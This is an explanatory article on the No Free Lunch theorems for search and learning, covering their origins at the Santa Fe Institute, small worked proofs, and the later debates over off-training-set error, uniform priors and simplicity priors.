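# The No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and the Santa Fe Institute

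## Where the theorems came from and the terms they use

The No Free Lunch (NFL) theorems are mathematical proofs that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem, and that the same holds for learning algorithms. David Wolpert, a physicist by training, proved the results about learning, and proved those about search together with William Macready. Both men were postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico when they circulated the first versions in 1995. The journal versions followed in 1996 and 1997. By the summer of 2020 the 1997 paper alone had more than 10,000 citations, according to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

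The claim surprised people who build algorithms, because their work is to make one algorithm better than another. Hill-climbing, a simple way to look for the highest value of something, starts anywhere, takes a small step, and keeps the step if the value goes up. Hill-descending keeps the step only if the value goes down. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready proved that if nothing is known about the problem, hill-climbing is no better on average at finding a maximum than hill-descending or picking points at random, although anyone looking for a maximum would expect it to be. Researchers also often applied a general-purpose search method to whatever problem they had, with little or no modification. Wolpert and Macready thought this "blind faith" was rarely justified. Their name for the result, "no free lunch", means that an algorithm does only as well as the knowledge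 of the problem that its designer has put into it allows.

### The basic terms

A **target function**, written f, is the unknown rule from inputs to outputs that an algorithm searches or tries to learn. It is like the wiring of an unlabeled vending machine, where the buttons are the inputs and the snacks are the outputs. The wiring is fixed, but the customer can discover it only by pressing buttons. Writers on search usually call f the objective function, and some call it the cost function or fitness function.

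A **search problem** is the task of finding an input that gives a good output. For example, a baker with a new oven might look for the temperature and baking time that make the best loaf, and has to bake a loaf to learn how good each combination is. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next input to try, based on the results so far.

In a **learning problem**, the aim is to guess a whole function from a fixed set of examples, called the training data. Suppose a shopper has cut open twenty melons, recorded the color, weight and ripeness of each, and now wants to judge other melons without cutting them. A learning algorithm is any procedure that turns the twenty records into a prediction for every melon. The shopper could get the first twenty right from memory, but that wouldn't help with the others. Wolpert therefore used the **off-training-set error**, which counts only mistakes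 on inputs outside the training data.

A **prior over problems**, written P(f), is a probability distribution over target functions. Someone using an unfamiliar vending machine expects neighboring buttons to give similar snacks, and so treats some wirings as more probable than others. If the machine has ten buttons and each gives either crisps or chocolate, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible wirings. A **uniform average** gives every wiring the same weight, including the great majority in which the snacks follow no pattern. A prior based on how people really stock machines would put most of its weight on a few dozen.

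Finally, an **inductive bias** is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction to another when the data fit both. Suppose two people are asked to continue the series 2, 4, 8. One sees doubling and answers 16, while the other sees steps of 2 and then 4, expects a step of 6, and answers 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so each person's choice depends on something they brought to the puzzle. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness or error. An inductive bias also differs from a prior over problems, P(f), because the prior describes the world and the bias belongs to the learner, so a learner can have a strong bias that suits the world badly.

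### Hume, Mitchell and Schaffer

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the worry behind the theorems when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow, for example, because it has nourished them until now. Pointing out that such expectations have usually come true doesn't justify them, because that already assumes the past is a guide to the future. Wolpert describes the theorems, loosely, as a formalization and elaboration of such doubts about induction. Hume had no way to count the possible worlds in which a given habit of reasoning succeeds or fails, but the theorems compare them over a precisely defined set.

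Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, brought the question into machine learning in 1980 with a report on why programs that generalize need biases. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict agreement with the examples, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of the subject. He argued that a program with no such basis cannot get beyond its examples. It has to keep every rule that fits them, and for any new melon those rules divide evenly between "ripe" and "unripe". His argument made it hard to see how a program could learn without bias, which programmers had tended to think of as a defect to remove. He left open which bias to choose.

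Cullen Schaffer, another machine-learning researcher, came closest to the theorems before their publication, in an exchange with Wolpert. In 1993 Schaffer published experiments against the common beliefs that penalizing complicated functions improves a learner's predictions and that cross-validation, which tests candidate algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best, is an effective way to choose among them. Wolpert (1993), in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, proved mathematically that Schaffer's contentions were valid, but warned that some of the experiments needed cautious interpretation.

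A year later, Schaffer (1994) proved in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that positive performance in some learning situations must be balanced by an equal amount of negative performance in others. Schaffer had worked from a preprint of Wolpert's full account of learning, which reached a journal only in 1996, and Wolpert credits him with popularizing the result. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepted Schaffer's mathematics but objected to adding up performance over all targets without regard to how probable each one is. Critics have raised the same objection to the NFL theorems ever since.

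### The papers from 1992 to 1997

Wolpert had been working toward a general account of learning since his doctorate, which he finished in 1989 with a dissertation on neural networks and generalization. As a postdoc at Los Alamos National Laboratory, he wrote *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*, in which he tried to study learning without reference to any particular model. He treated a "generalizer" as a set of mathematical functions and asked what criteria should govern its behavior.

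*On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, published in the journal *Complex Systems* in 1992, is the first paper in which the later result is recognizable. In it, Wolpert proved that reasoning alone, without assumptions about the world, cannot justify a link between reproducing a training set and predicting well outside it. Anyone who trains a neural network by back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting a network until it fits its examples, is therefore relying on an assumption about the physical universe. Wolpert represented the universe and the learner as vectors and expressed this assumption through an inner product of the two, which roughly measures how well they line up. The later papers on search use the same device.

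Two Santa Fe working papers followed in early 1995. In the first, number 95-01-003, Wolpert (1995) showed that for any two learning algorithms, loosely speaking, the first has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many targets as the second does. This holds for error measures that only count right and wrong answers. For some others, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, he found that some algorithms have an advantage before any data come in. Popular versions of the theorems usually leave out this exception.

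The second working paper, number 95-02-010, was Wolpert and Macready (1995), *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*. It extended the idea from learning to search and introduced the name. Besides the famous theorem, its topics included benchmarks for judging a particular search algorithm, problems that change over time, and whether an algorithm's results so far on a problem help predict how it will do on the rest of that problem.

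The learning paper then became two articles in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1996. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* contains the equalities, and its abstract repeats much of the working paper's wording. Its companion, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), contains the exceptions.

The search paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), appeared in the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, a journal on search methods modeled on evolution. Most later writers who mention "the" No Free Lunch theorem are referring to this paper. Wolpert and Macready write in the abstract that a gain over one class of problems is offset by worse performance over another.

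### What the Santa Fe Institute contributed

The Santa Fe Institute is a private, not-for-profit research and education center, founded in 1984, whose scientists look for patterns common to complex physical, biological, social and technological systems, according to its teaching site, Complexity Explorer. Most of its founders were scientists at nearby Los Alamos. Wolpert attended one of the institute's first summer schools in 1988, before he had finished his doctorate. After a fellowship at Los Alamos, he held a postdoctoral post at the institute from November 1991 to March 1996, according to his curriculum vitae on the institute's website. Macready was also a postdoctoral researcher there, according to the biographical notes in SFI Press' *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*.

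Besides the two posts, the institute provided money, which Wolpert and Macready acknowledge in the search paper, and a quick way to circulate results. Its working-paper series accepted manuscripts bound for journals, so other researchers could read and dispute the theorems one or two years before the journals printed them. The cover notice on a later paper in the series, Wolpert (2012), *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, says that working papers do not necessarily represent the institute's views. It also says that, except for papers by external faculty, the work must come from the institute itself, from a visit or collaboration there, or from one of its grants.

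The institute's subject also influenced the search paper. Researchers there often used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by keeping a population of candidate solutions, discarding the poor ones and recombining the good ones. Many people took the success of living things as evidence that this is a good way to search. Wolpert and Macready disagreed. A biologist sees only the organisms alive now, and because selection keeps the fitter ones, the average fitness of a generation rises almost by definition. An engineer wants the best design ever tried and can keep a record of them all. Nobody has compared natural selection with an alternative by the best design each has found, and Wolpert and Macready wrote that, for all anyone knows, breeding only the *least* fit might have found better organisms in the long run. They assumed an unchanging environment, which they admitted was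 unrealistic, and allowed that breeding the least fit might do badly in a changing one. The argument shows only that natural selection is unproven as a search method.

Los Alamos supported the early theory of generalization and the research behind the 1992 paper, although Wolpert had moved to Santa Fe by the time it appeared. While holding his post at the institute, he also worked for a company called TXN, as a consultant from May 1993 and as director of research from July 1995. He helped TXN develop a system to detect telephone fraud, and in the search paper he thanks it for funding. In April 1996 he went to IBM's Almaden Research Center in California to manage research on data mining, and he stayed until May 1997. The journal versions appeared while he was at IBM, but the central results were already in the working papers of 1995.

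Wolpert joined the Santa Fe Institute's resident faculty in September 2013, at first half-time (Santa Fe Institute, 2013), and the institute's *David Wolpert* page now lists him as Professor. In December 2024 the institute's press reprinted the 1997 paper as chapter 84 of *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. The four-volume collection reproduces 89 twentieth-century papers with new introductions (Santa Fe Institute, *Four-volume "Foundational Papers" project reflects on a century of complexity science*, 2024).

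The introduction to the reprint in *No Free Lunch* gives a fair idea of how people in the field still react to the theorems. In it, Strauss and Balasubramanian call the theorems "absolutely infuriating" and suggest that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how their new algorithm escapes the result. They write that researchers who show that an algorithm wins on a set of test problems have in effect proved that it is worse. This is slightly overstated, because the theorem implies only that the algorithm must do worse than its rivals on average over all the *other* possible problems, making their overall averages equal. The algorithm may still be the right choice for problems that resemble the tests.

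## What the theorems prove

The overall averages are exactly equal, but this result depends on what counts as a problem, an algorithm and a score. For search, Wolpert and Macready assumed that the numbers of possible inputs and outputs are finite. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64. The algorithm gets information about the target function f only by evaluating it at one input at a time, and it never repeats an input. Its score depends only on the outputs it has found, and could be the highest of them, for example.

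Most general-purpose search methods meet these conditions, including genetic algorithms and hill-climbing, although every neighboring input that a hill-climber checks before taking a step counts as a look. Branch and bound does not meet them because it uses more than the outputs. It rules out whole groups of candidates by examining partly built solutions.

### The search theorem

Suppose two algorithms, a and b, each take m looks at a function, and let y be any list of m outputs. The theorem is that

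Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, b)

Here P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the outputs in y, in that order, when f is the target function. Σ<sub>f</sub> sums this probability over every possible f. If an algorithm makes no random choices, the probability is 1 or 0, so the sum is the number of functions on which the algorithm finds y. In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) also write the theorem as an equality between two counts.

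As a small example, let the inputs be 1, 2 and 3, and let each output be 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible functions, and each can be written as three digits, so 011 is the function with f(1) = 0, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 1. The aim is to find a 1 within two looks. The algorithm "1-then-2" looks at input 1 and then at input 2, while "3-then-2" looks at input 3 and then at input 2.

| Function | Non-decreasing? | Does 1-then-2 find a 1? | Does 3-then-2 find a 1? | Does f(3) equal f(2)? |
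|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 001 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 010 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 011 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 110 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Both algorithms succeed on six of the eight functions. On the four non-decreasing functions, whose outputs never fall from one input to the next, 1-then-2 succeeds on two and 3-then-2 on three. On the other four, 1-then-2 succeeds on all four and 3-then-2 on three. Someone who knows the function is non-decreasing should therefore start at input 3, where a 1 is most likely to be, but starting there has no advantage without that knowledge.

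### The counting proof

Counting the functions on which an algorithm finds a 0 and then a 1 shows why the totals must agree. The algorithm has no results before its first look, so it starts with the same input for all eight functions. Four of them have a 0 there. The algorithm may use this result to choose its next input, but the result is 0 for all four functions, so it chooses the same new input for each. Two of the four have a 1 there, one for each possible output of the remaining input, so exactly two functions give the list 0, 1.

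1-then-2 produces the list 0, 1 on the functions 010 and 011, and 3-then-2 produces it on 010 and 110. An algorithm that starts at input 1, then goes to input 3 after a 0 or input 2 after a 1, produces it on 001 and 011. Every algorithm produces this list on 2 functions, though which 2 depends on the algorithm. The same is true of the lists 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 1, 1. Three of the four lists contain a 1, so every algorithm succeeds on 6 functions.

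The general proof uses the same argument. There are n inputs and k possible outputs. If an algorithm looks at m different inputs and finds a given list of outputs, the function's outputs at those m inputs are known. Each of the other n − m inputs can still have any of the k outputs, so k<sup>n−m</sup> functions produce the list, whichever algorithm is searching. Wolpert and Macready proved this by induction, starting from k<sup>n−1</sup> functions after one look and dividing by k at each further look. They explained that, over all functions together, an algorithm's past results have no bearing on its future ones. The proof also covers algorithms that make random choices.

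Every list of outputs turns up equally often, so any score calculated from the outputs has the same average for all algorithms. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, worked through a slightly larger case, with four inputs and 16 functions. The aim was to find an output of 0, and Sroka counted four looks for the one function that has no 0. Each of the 24 possible fixed orders of looking took from one to four looks on individual functions and 30 looks in total across all 16.

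The average performance that all algorithms share can be good. With two possible outputs, every algorithm finds a 1 within m looks on a fraction 1 − 1/2<sup>m</sup> of all functions. This is three quarters after two looks and more than 99.9% after ten, however many inputs there are, because 1s are common in most functions. Search is harder when good inputs are rare. If g of the n inputs are good and could be anywhere, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of looks needed to find one as (n + 1)/(g + 1). With a single good input among a million, that is about 500,000. Wolpert and Macready proposed averages of this kind as benchmarks, since an algorithm that does no better than average on a problem is not well suited to it.

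They also proved a version for functions that change between looks. They fixed the function present at the first look and averaged over all the ways it could change afterwards, provided that two different functions never turned into the same one. On that average, all algorithms again do equally well after the first look. The result can fail if the pattern of change is fixed. For example, if every output moves one input to the right after each look, an algorithm that also moves one to the right keeps finding the same output.

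In another result, Wolpert and Macready kept the function fixed and averaged over algorithms instead. Suppose someone runs two algorithms on a problem for a while and then has to continue with one of them. On average over all pairs of algorithms, continuing with the one that has done better so far gives no better results than continuing with the other. An algorithm's better record is therefore a reason to choose it only under some further assumption about how the algorithms relate to the function.

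### The learning theorem

In learning, the algorithm doesn't choose where to look, because its training data are fixed. The simplest version of the theorem uses zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If all target functions are equally likely, then for any training data d and any two learning algorithms A and B, Wolpert writes

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where Φ is the off-training-set error and E stands for its expected value. With two possible outputs, that value is always 1/2, the same as for guessing.

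The eight functions show why. Suppose two learners are given f(1) and f(2) and must predict f(3). One predicts that f(3) equals f(2), and the other predicts the opposite. Whatever the first two outputs are, exactly two of the eight functions fit them, and these two differ at input 3. Any prediction is therefore right for one of the two, so each learner is right on 4 of the 8 functions.

Among the four non-decreasing functions, however, copying f(2) is right on three and doing the opposite is right on one. If the first two values are 0, 1 or 1, 1, the third must be 1, as the copying rule predicts. If they are 0, 0, the third can be either 0 or 1, so no rule can be right on both 000 and 001. Therefore, no rule can do better than copying on this set.

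In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a related case in which someone predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the previous days' breakfasts. Over three days there are again eight possible histories. A prediction method needs an answer for each of seven situations: no history yet, two possible histories after one day, and four after two days. There are therefore 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. All the methods therefore have the same spread of results as well as the same average.

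The theorem would fail if the error also counted inputs in the training data. In the eight-function example, a learner that remembers f(1) and f(2) would then be wrong on 1/6 of the inputs on average, while a learner that contradicted its data would be wrong on 5/6. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most of learning theory counts those inputs. They think Wolpert's reason for leaving them out is weaker if the same input can have different outputs on different occasions, because the learner then still has something to estimate at inputs it has already seen.

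According to *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, low error on a large training set does not make low error on inputs outside that set likely, even if the learner has a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (it can fit only a limited variety of patterns).

### Performance as a match between algorithm and problem

The uniform average is one special case of a formula that works for any prior over problems, P(f). For search, the formula is

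P(y | m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, a) P(f)

The first factor in the sum describes how the algorithm behaves on each function, regardless of how likely that function is. The second factor doesn't depend on the algorithm. The sum is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Wolpert's 1992 paper uses the inner product to measure alignment.

In the order of the table, the lists for success within two looks are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for 1-then-2 and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) for 3-then-2. If every function has probability 1/8, both algorithms succeed with probability 6/8. If each non-decreasing function has probability 1/4, 1-then-2 succeeds with probability 2/4 and 3-then-2 with probability 3/4. The lists differ only at 001 and 100, so under any prior the advantage of 3-then-2 is P(001) − P(100). A prior that divides all its weight between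 000 and 111 is far from uniform, but it gives neither algorithm an advantage.

Wolpert and Macready also describe this geometrically. In a space with one dimension for each function, every algorithm and every prior is a vector. The uniform prior points along the diagonal, and the algorithms' vectors all make the same angle with it, so they form a cone around it. A prior that points in another direction may lie closer to some algorithms than to others, and the best algorithm for that prior is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with it.

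This is how the theorem allows for algorithms that work well in practice. The traveling salesman problem, for instance, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Wolpert presumes that many years of research on it have produced algorithms aligned with the trips that interest researchers, even though nobody wrote down the P(f). The formula is hard to use for designing algorithms because, as Wolpert and Macready admit, it is often difficult to settle on a plausible P(f) and to work out which algorithm suits it best.

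A similar formula applies to learning. If the loss treats the prediction and the truth symmetrically, the formula matches the learner's predictions with the probability of each target function given the training data. Wolpert has also averaged over priors instead of functions, and every search algorithm again has the same average performance when all possible priors P(f) are weighted equally. Knowing only that the real P(f) is not uniform therefore doesn't help in choosing an algorithm.

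### Which sets of functions make algorithms equal

Algorithms can also be equal on a smaller set of functions, provided the set is **closed under permutation**: shuffling the outputs of any member among the inputs always gives a member of the set. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed because it contains every way of placing a single 1. The set of four non-decreasing functions is not closed, because shuffling 001 can give 010, which is not in the set.

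Igel and Toussaint present the result as the sharpened No Free Lunch theorem. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on the set, by every possible score, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The counting proof also works for closed sets. In {001, 010, 100}, for example, an algorithm that has found a 0 in any position has one 0 and one 1 left to find, and the set contains both ways of placing them.

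Closed sets are rare. The eight functions fall into four groups according to whether they have zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains either all or none of each group, so only 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 of the 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. With one more input, only 31 of 65,535 are. In general, with n inputs and k possible outputs, Igel and Toussaint give the number of non-empty closed sets as 2<sup>G</sup> − 1, where G is the number of ways to choose n things from n + k − 1. The total number of non-empty sets is 2<sup>F</sup> − 1, where F = k<sup>n</sup> is the number of functions.

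A set picked at random is therefore very unlikely to be closed. Since real problems are not picked at random, Igel and Toussaint also looked at conditions that real problems often meet. Suppose temperatures along a road range from 0 to 30 degrees, but neighboring points never differ by more than 2. Shuffling the temperatures would put very different values side by side, so the set of possible temperature records is not closed. Limiting the number of separate low points has the same effect, if the limit is below the highest number possible.

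The theorem also holds for some priors that are not uniform. All algorithms perform equally if and only if functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely, and so must 011, 101 and 110, while 000 and 111 can have any probability.

A set that isn't closed may still offer very little advantage. Marshall and Hinton point out in *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) that, for such a set, the theorem implies only that *some* score separates *some* pair of algorithms. For example, the set {001, 100} isn't closed, but an algorithm that looks at input 1 then 2 and one that looks at input 3 then 2 each succeed on one of its two functions. An algorithm that looks at inputs 1 and 3 succeeds on both. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) includes the same caution about a class of functions that are sums of terms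 that each depend on two variables. The class isn't closed, but this alone doesn't identify a better algorithm for it.

### Repeated looks, running time and other exceptions

Many real algorithms keep no record of the inputs they have tried and sometimes look at the same one again. Wolpert and Macready counted only looks at new inputs, so repeats did not affect their comparison. If repeats count, algorithms are no longer equal. Looking at input 1 twice finds an output of 1 on only 4 of the 8 functions, while looking at two different inputs finds one on 6. Marshall and Hinton proved that, for any prior, a randomly chosen search without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen search with avoidable repeats. This holds for any score that depends only on which different outputs the search has found and never falls when it finds more. The result is about randomly chosen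 algorithms, so a particular algorithm that repeats inputs may still be better on a problem it suits.

The theorems also don't account for running time. An algorithm that takes a second to choose each input and one that takes an hour count as equal if they find the same outputs in the same number of evaluations.

Other exceptions come from changing the kind of problem or how it is scored. Wolpert notes that in coevolution, where candidates such as game-playing programs compete against one another, some search algorithms are better than others on average over all problems. With quadratic loss, the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, a learner that always answers 1/2 for f(3) has an error of 1/4 on all eight functions, while any learner that answers 0 or 1 has an average error of 1/2. For functions on a continuous range of inputs, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, Alabert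 and colleagues proved under mild technical conditions that algorithms perform equally only in trivial cases, essentially when each function has the same output everywhere.

Two algorithms with equal averages can also differ when compared one function at a time. Suppose an algorithm scores 2 points for finding a 1 on the first look, 1 point for finding it on the second, and none for not finding it. Over the eight functions, 1-then-2 scores 10 points, and so does 2-then-3, which looks at input 2 and then at input 3. On 100, 1-then-2 wins by 2 points to 0, but 2-then-3 never wins by 2 points, because it would need to find a 1 at input 2, and 1-then-2 would find that 1 too. It makes up the difference by winning by a single point on three functions, 001, 010 and 011, while 1-then-2 does so only on 101. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being badly beaten by the other algorithm would therefore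 choose 1-then-2.

Wolpert and Macready proved that such asymmetries exist, using an example with three inputs and three outputs. They also proved that none can arise if the two algorithms never look at any of the same inputs. Wolpert has speculated that head-to-head differences might eventually justify some methods that nearly everyone uses, such as cross-validation. When he and Macready published the proof, though, nobody knew how common the differences were.

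## What follows about inductive bias, and the dispute over averaging across all problems

Since all learners have the same average off-training-set error, training data alone cannot favor one learner over another. A learner that does better than guessing on new inputs does so because its inductive bias suits the target functions it is applied to, and anyone who expects it to keep doing so is assuming something about the world. Wolpert applies this conclusion even to the methods scientists use to choose between learners.

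### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same training data and the same favorite learning algorithms. Scientist A uses cross-validation, choosing the algorithm with the fewest errors on held-out data. Scientist B runs the same tests but chooses the algorithm with the most errors, a procedure called **anti-cross-validation**. Each then trains the chosen algorithm on all the data and makes predictions.

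Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is a rule that turns training data into predictions. That makes it a learning algorithm too, so the theorem applies to it. Averaged over all target functions, A and B do equally well on new inputs.

For the eight functions on three inputs, suppose the list has two rules, one that copies the previous output and one that reverses it. The scientists check which rule would have predicted f(2) from f(1). A then uses that rule to predict f(3), and B uses the other. A is right on 000, 010, 101 and 111, where the same rule works both times, and B is right on the other four.

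Knowing that the function is non-decreasing doesn't help choose between them, because A is then right on 000 and 111 and B on 001 and 011. Always copying would be right on three of those four. A case for cross-validation therefore needs an assumption about how the likely functions relate to the algorithms on the list, and Wolpert says that nobody has ever formalized one. He finds this odd, because scientists often argue over whether to favor smooth or simple functions but never over this assumption. Yet researchers rely on it whenever they judge a theory by experiments done after the theory was proposed.

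### The choice of error measure

A and B perform equally only if errors on inputs in the training data don't count. Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected to excluding these errors. He pointed out that if the test inputs come from one fixed distribution, the theorem requires that no input that could appear in training can appear in the test. He compared this to training a neural network to recognize faces by showing it handwritten characters. If the test distribution instead changes with each training set, the learner might face an adversary who chooses the test after seeing the training data.

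Baxter added that the negative conclusion doesn't apply as long as test inputs can repeat training inputs, even if there are so many possible inputs that this almost never happens. This is strictly true but makes little difference. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, 1,000 of them are in the training data, and all target functions are equally likely. On average, a learner that remembers its data is then wrong on 49.95% of test cases, while one that contradicts its data is wrong on 50.05%.

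Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, worked out how far off-training-set error can differ from standard generalization error, which counts all inputs. The difference is at most the probability that a new case repeats an input from the training data. Nobody knows this probability exactly, but if it were large, some inputs would probably appear more than once in the training data. By counting such repeats, they derived a limit on the difference that holds with 95% confidence for any learner.

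They calculated the limit for 17 public data sets. The limit was 0.04 for a set with 4,177 cases and no repeats, and below 0.17 for 11 of the 17 sets. It was useless for a set of breast-cancer records with 236 repeats among 699 cases. Roos and colleagues concluded that guarantees about standard error often carry over to unseen inputs with little loss. They still thought off-training-set error was worth studying, because real data sets contain repeats and "generalization" usually means success on new cases.

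Many of learning theory's guarantees fix the target function and average over the training sets it might produce. Wolpert calls this backwards, because in practice people know the training set and not the function. He adds that such a guarantee can't be turned into one for a known training set without an assumption about P(f), the probability distribution over target functions, however many inputs there are.

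For example, suppose someone writes down a yes-or-no rule before seeing any data, and the rule gets 20 out of 20 examples right. If all target functions are equally likely, this happens about one time in a million, so learning theory is correct that such a misleading record is rare. But when it happens, the rule is still as likely to be wrong as right on a new input. Whether to trust a perfect record therefore depends on how likely the rule was to be good before the data came in.

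### The uniform prior

Most people would trust the rule after 20 correct answers, because they don't believe that all target functions are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme example in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, a sequence of one million 1s. Under the uniform prior, the next item is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform prior therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which makes it unsurprising that all learners come out equal.

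Wolpert says he uses the uniform prior only as a tool, and doesn't claim that real problems follow it. But he expects anyone who prefers an algorithm to argue for a prior, P(f), that suits it. He answers critics of the uniform prior with his result that algorithms also perform equally on average over all possible priors. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, he concluded that the uniform prior is the average case, not an unusual one.

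This reply is weaker than it looks, because averaging over all priors with equal weight gives the uniform prior again, a step Wolpert's own proof uses. Suppose there are only two functions, and a prior gives one of them probability p and the other 1 − p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 count equally, each function has an average probability of 1/2. With more functions, symmetry gives them all the same average probability. Anyone who rejects equal weights for functions can reject equal weights for priors for the same reason.

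Sterkenburg and Grünwald also call the reply inconclusive, and they think it is up to Wolpert to justify the equal weights. They even doubt that the universe has an objective probability distribution over learning problems. However, they accept that for every rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This weaker claim needs no averaging, and it is enough to show that every such rule has an inductive bias. They reject the further claim that all the rules are equally good.

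### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms need a model from the user as well as data. The model, such as a set of candidate rules, expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. Mathematics can't show that the model is right, but it can show whether an algorithm makes good use of it.

Cross-validation passes this test. In a simple version, m algorithms train on half of n examples, and the one with the fewest errors on the other half is chosen. Its expected error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln m / n), whatever the target function. With 10 candidates and 1,000 examples, that is 4.8 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation's expected error is at most the same amount below the worst candidate's. If the candidates' expected errors range from 10% to 40%, Scientist A's expected error is at most 14.8%, and Scientist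 B's is at least 35.2%.

This is compatible with equal averages because B can win only by small margins. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the two candidates are "always 0" and "always 1". If the function is 0 everywhere, A makes no errors and B is wrong every time. If instead the function has fifty 0s and fifty 1s, and the training data happen to contain twelve 0s and eight 1s, A chooses "always 0". But only 38 of the other 80 outputs are 0, so B does slightly better. Only one function is 0 everywhere, while about 10<sup>29</sup> have fifty of each, so B's many small wins offset A's rare large ones.

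The guarantees imply that this pattern is general. With 10 candidates and 1,000 examples, B never beats A by more than 9.6 points in expected standard error, while A can beat B by as much as 100. Nearly the same holds for off-training-set error when repeats are rare. Wolpert thought this kind of head-to-head difference might one day justify cross-validation. Someone who prefers many tiny losses to one huge loss has a reason to choose A, without assuming anything about P(f).

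Cross-validation doesn't help if all the candidates are bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the model needs its own justification, and that looking for one soon leads back to Hume's problem. Neural networks are an especially hard case because they can represent almost any continuous function, so choosing one as the model rules out very little. Much of the bias seems to come from the training method, which tends to find simple solutions.

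### Simplicity priors

Researchers often measure simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. The uniform average is therefore almost entirely an average over functions with no pattern.

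A **simplicity prior** gives more weight to functions that a short program can produce. The computer scientists Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued for such a prior in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2013). In Goldblum and colleagues' summary of the argument, a preference for simple functions is enough for learning when the data are simple. A rough imitation of this prior gives 000 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each, and each of the other six functions 1/12. After the outputs 0, 0, another 0 has probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. Scientist A is right two thirds of the time, and Scientist B one third.

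Wolpert replies that this only means choosing a prior under which some algorithms do better, which the theorems allow. He is right about the logic, but whether real problems are simple is still an open question. Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence in both data and learners. They used a standard compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data at random, the same program reduced it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the pattern was in the order.

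To see whether learners also favor simplicity, they had versions of the language model GPT-2 each generate 100,000 sequences of 100 bits. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0101... has complexity 2. Random sequences averaged 98.4, untrained GPT-2 models with random settings averaged 98.0, and models trained on text averaged between 46 and 61. The difference between random sequences and those from untrained models is tiny, though too consistent to be chance. Nearly all of the preference for simple sequences in this test came from training on human-written text.

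In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one learner could work well on both small and large data sets. GoogLeNet, a small image-recognition network, does well on the small collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the larger ViT-B/16 does better on the much bigger ImageNet. They combined the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. The table shows the percentage of test images that each learner classified correctly.

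| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

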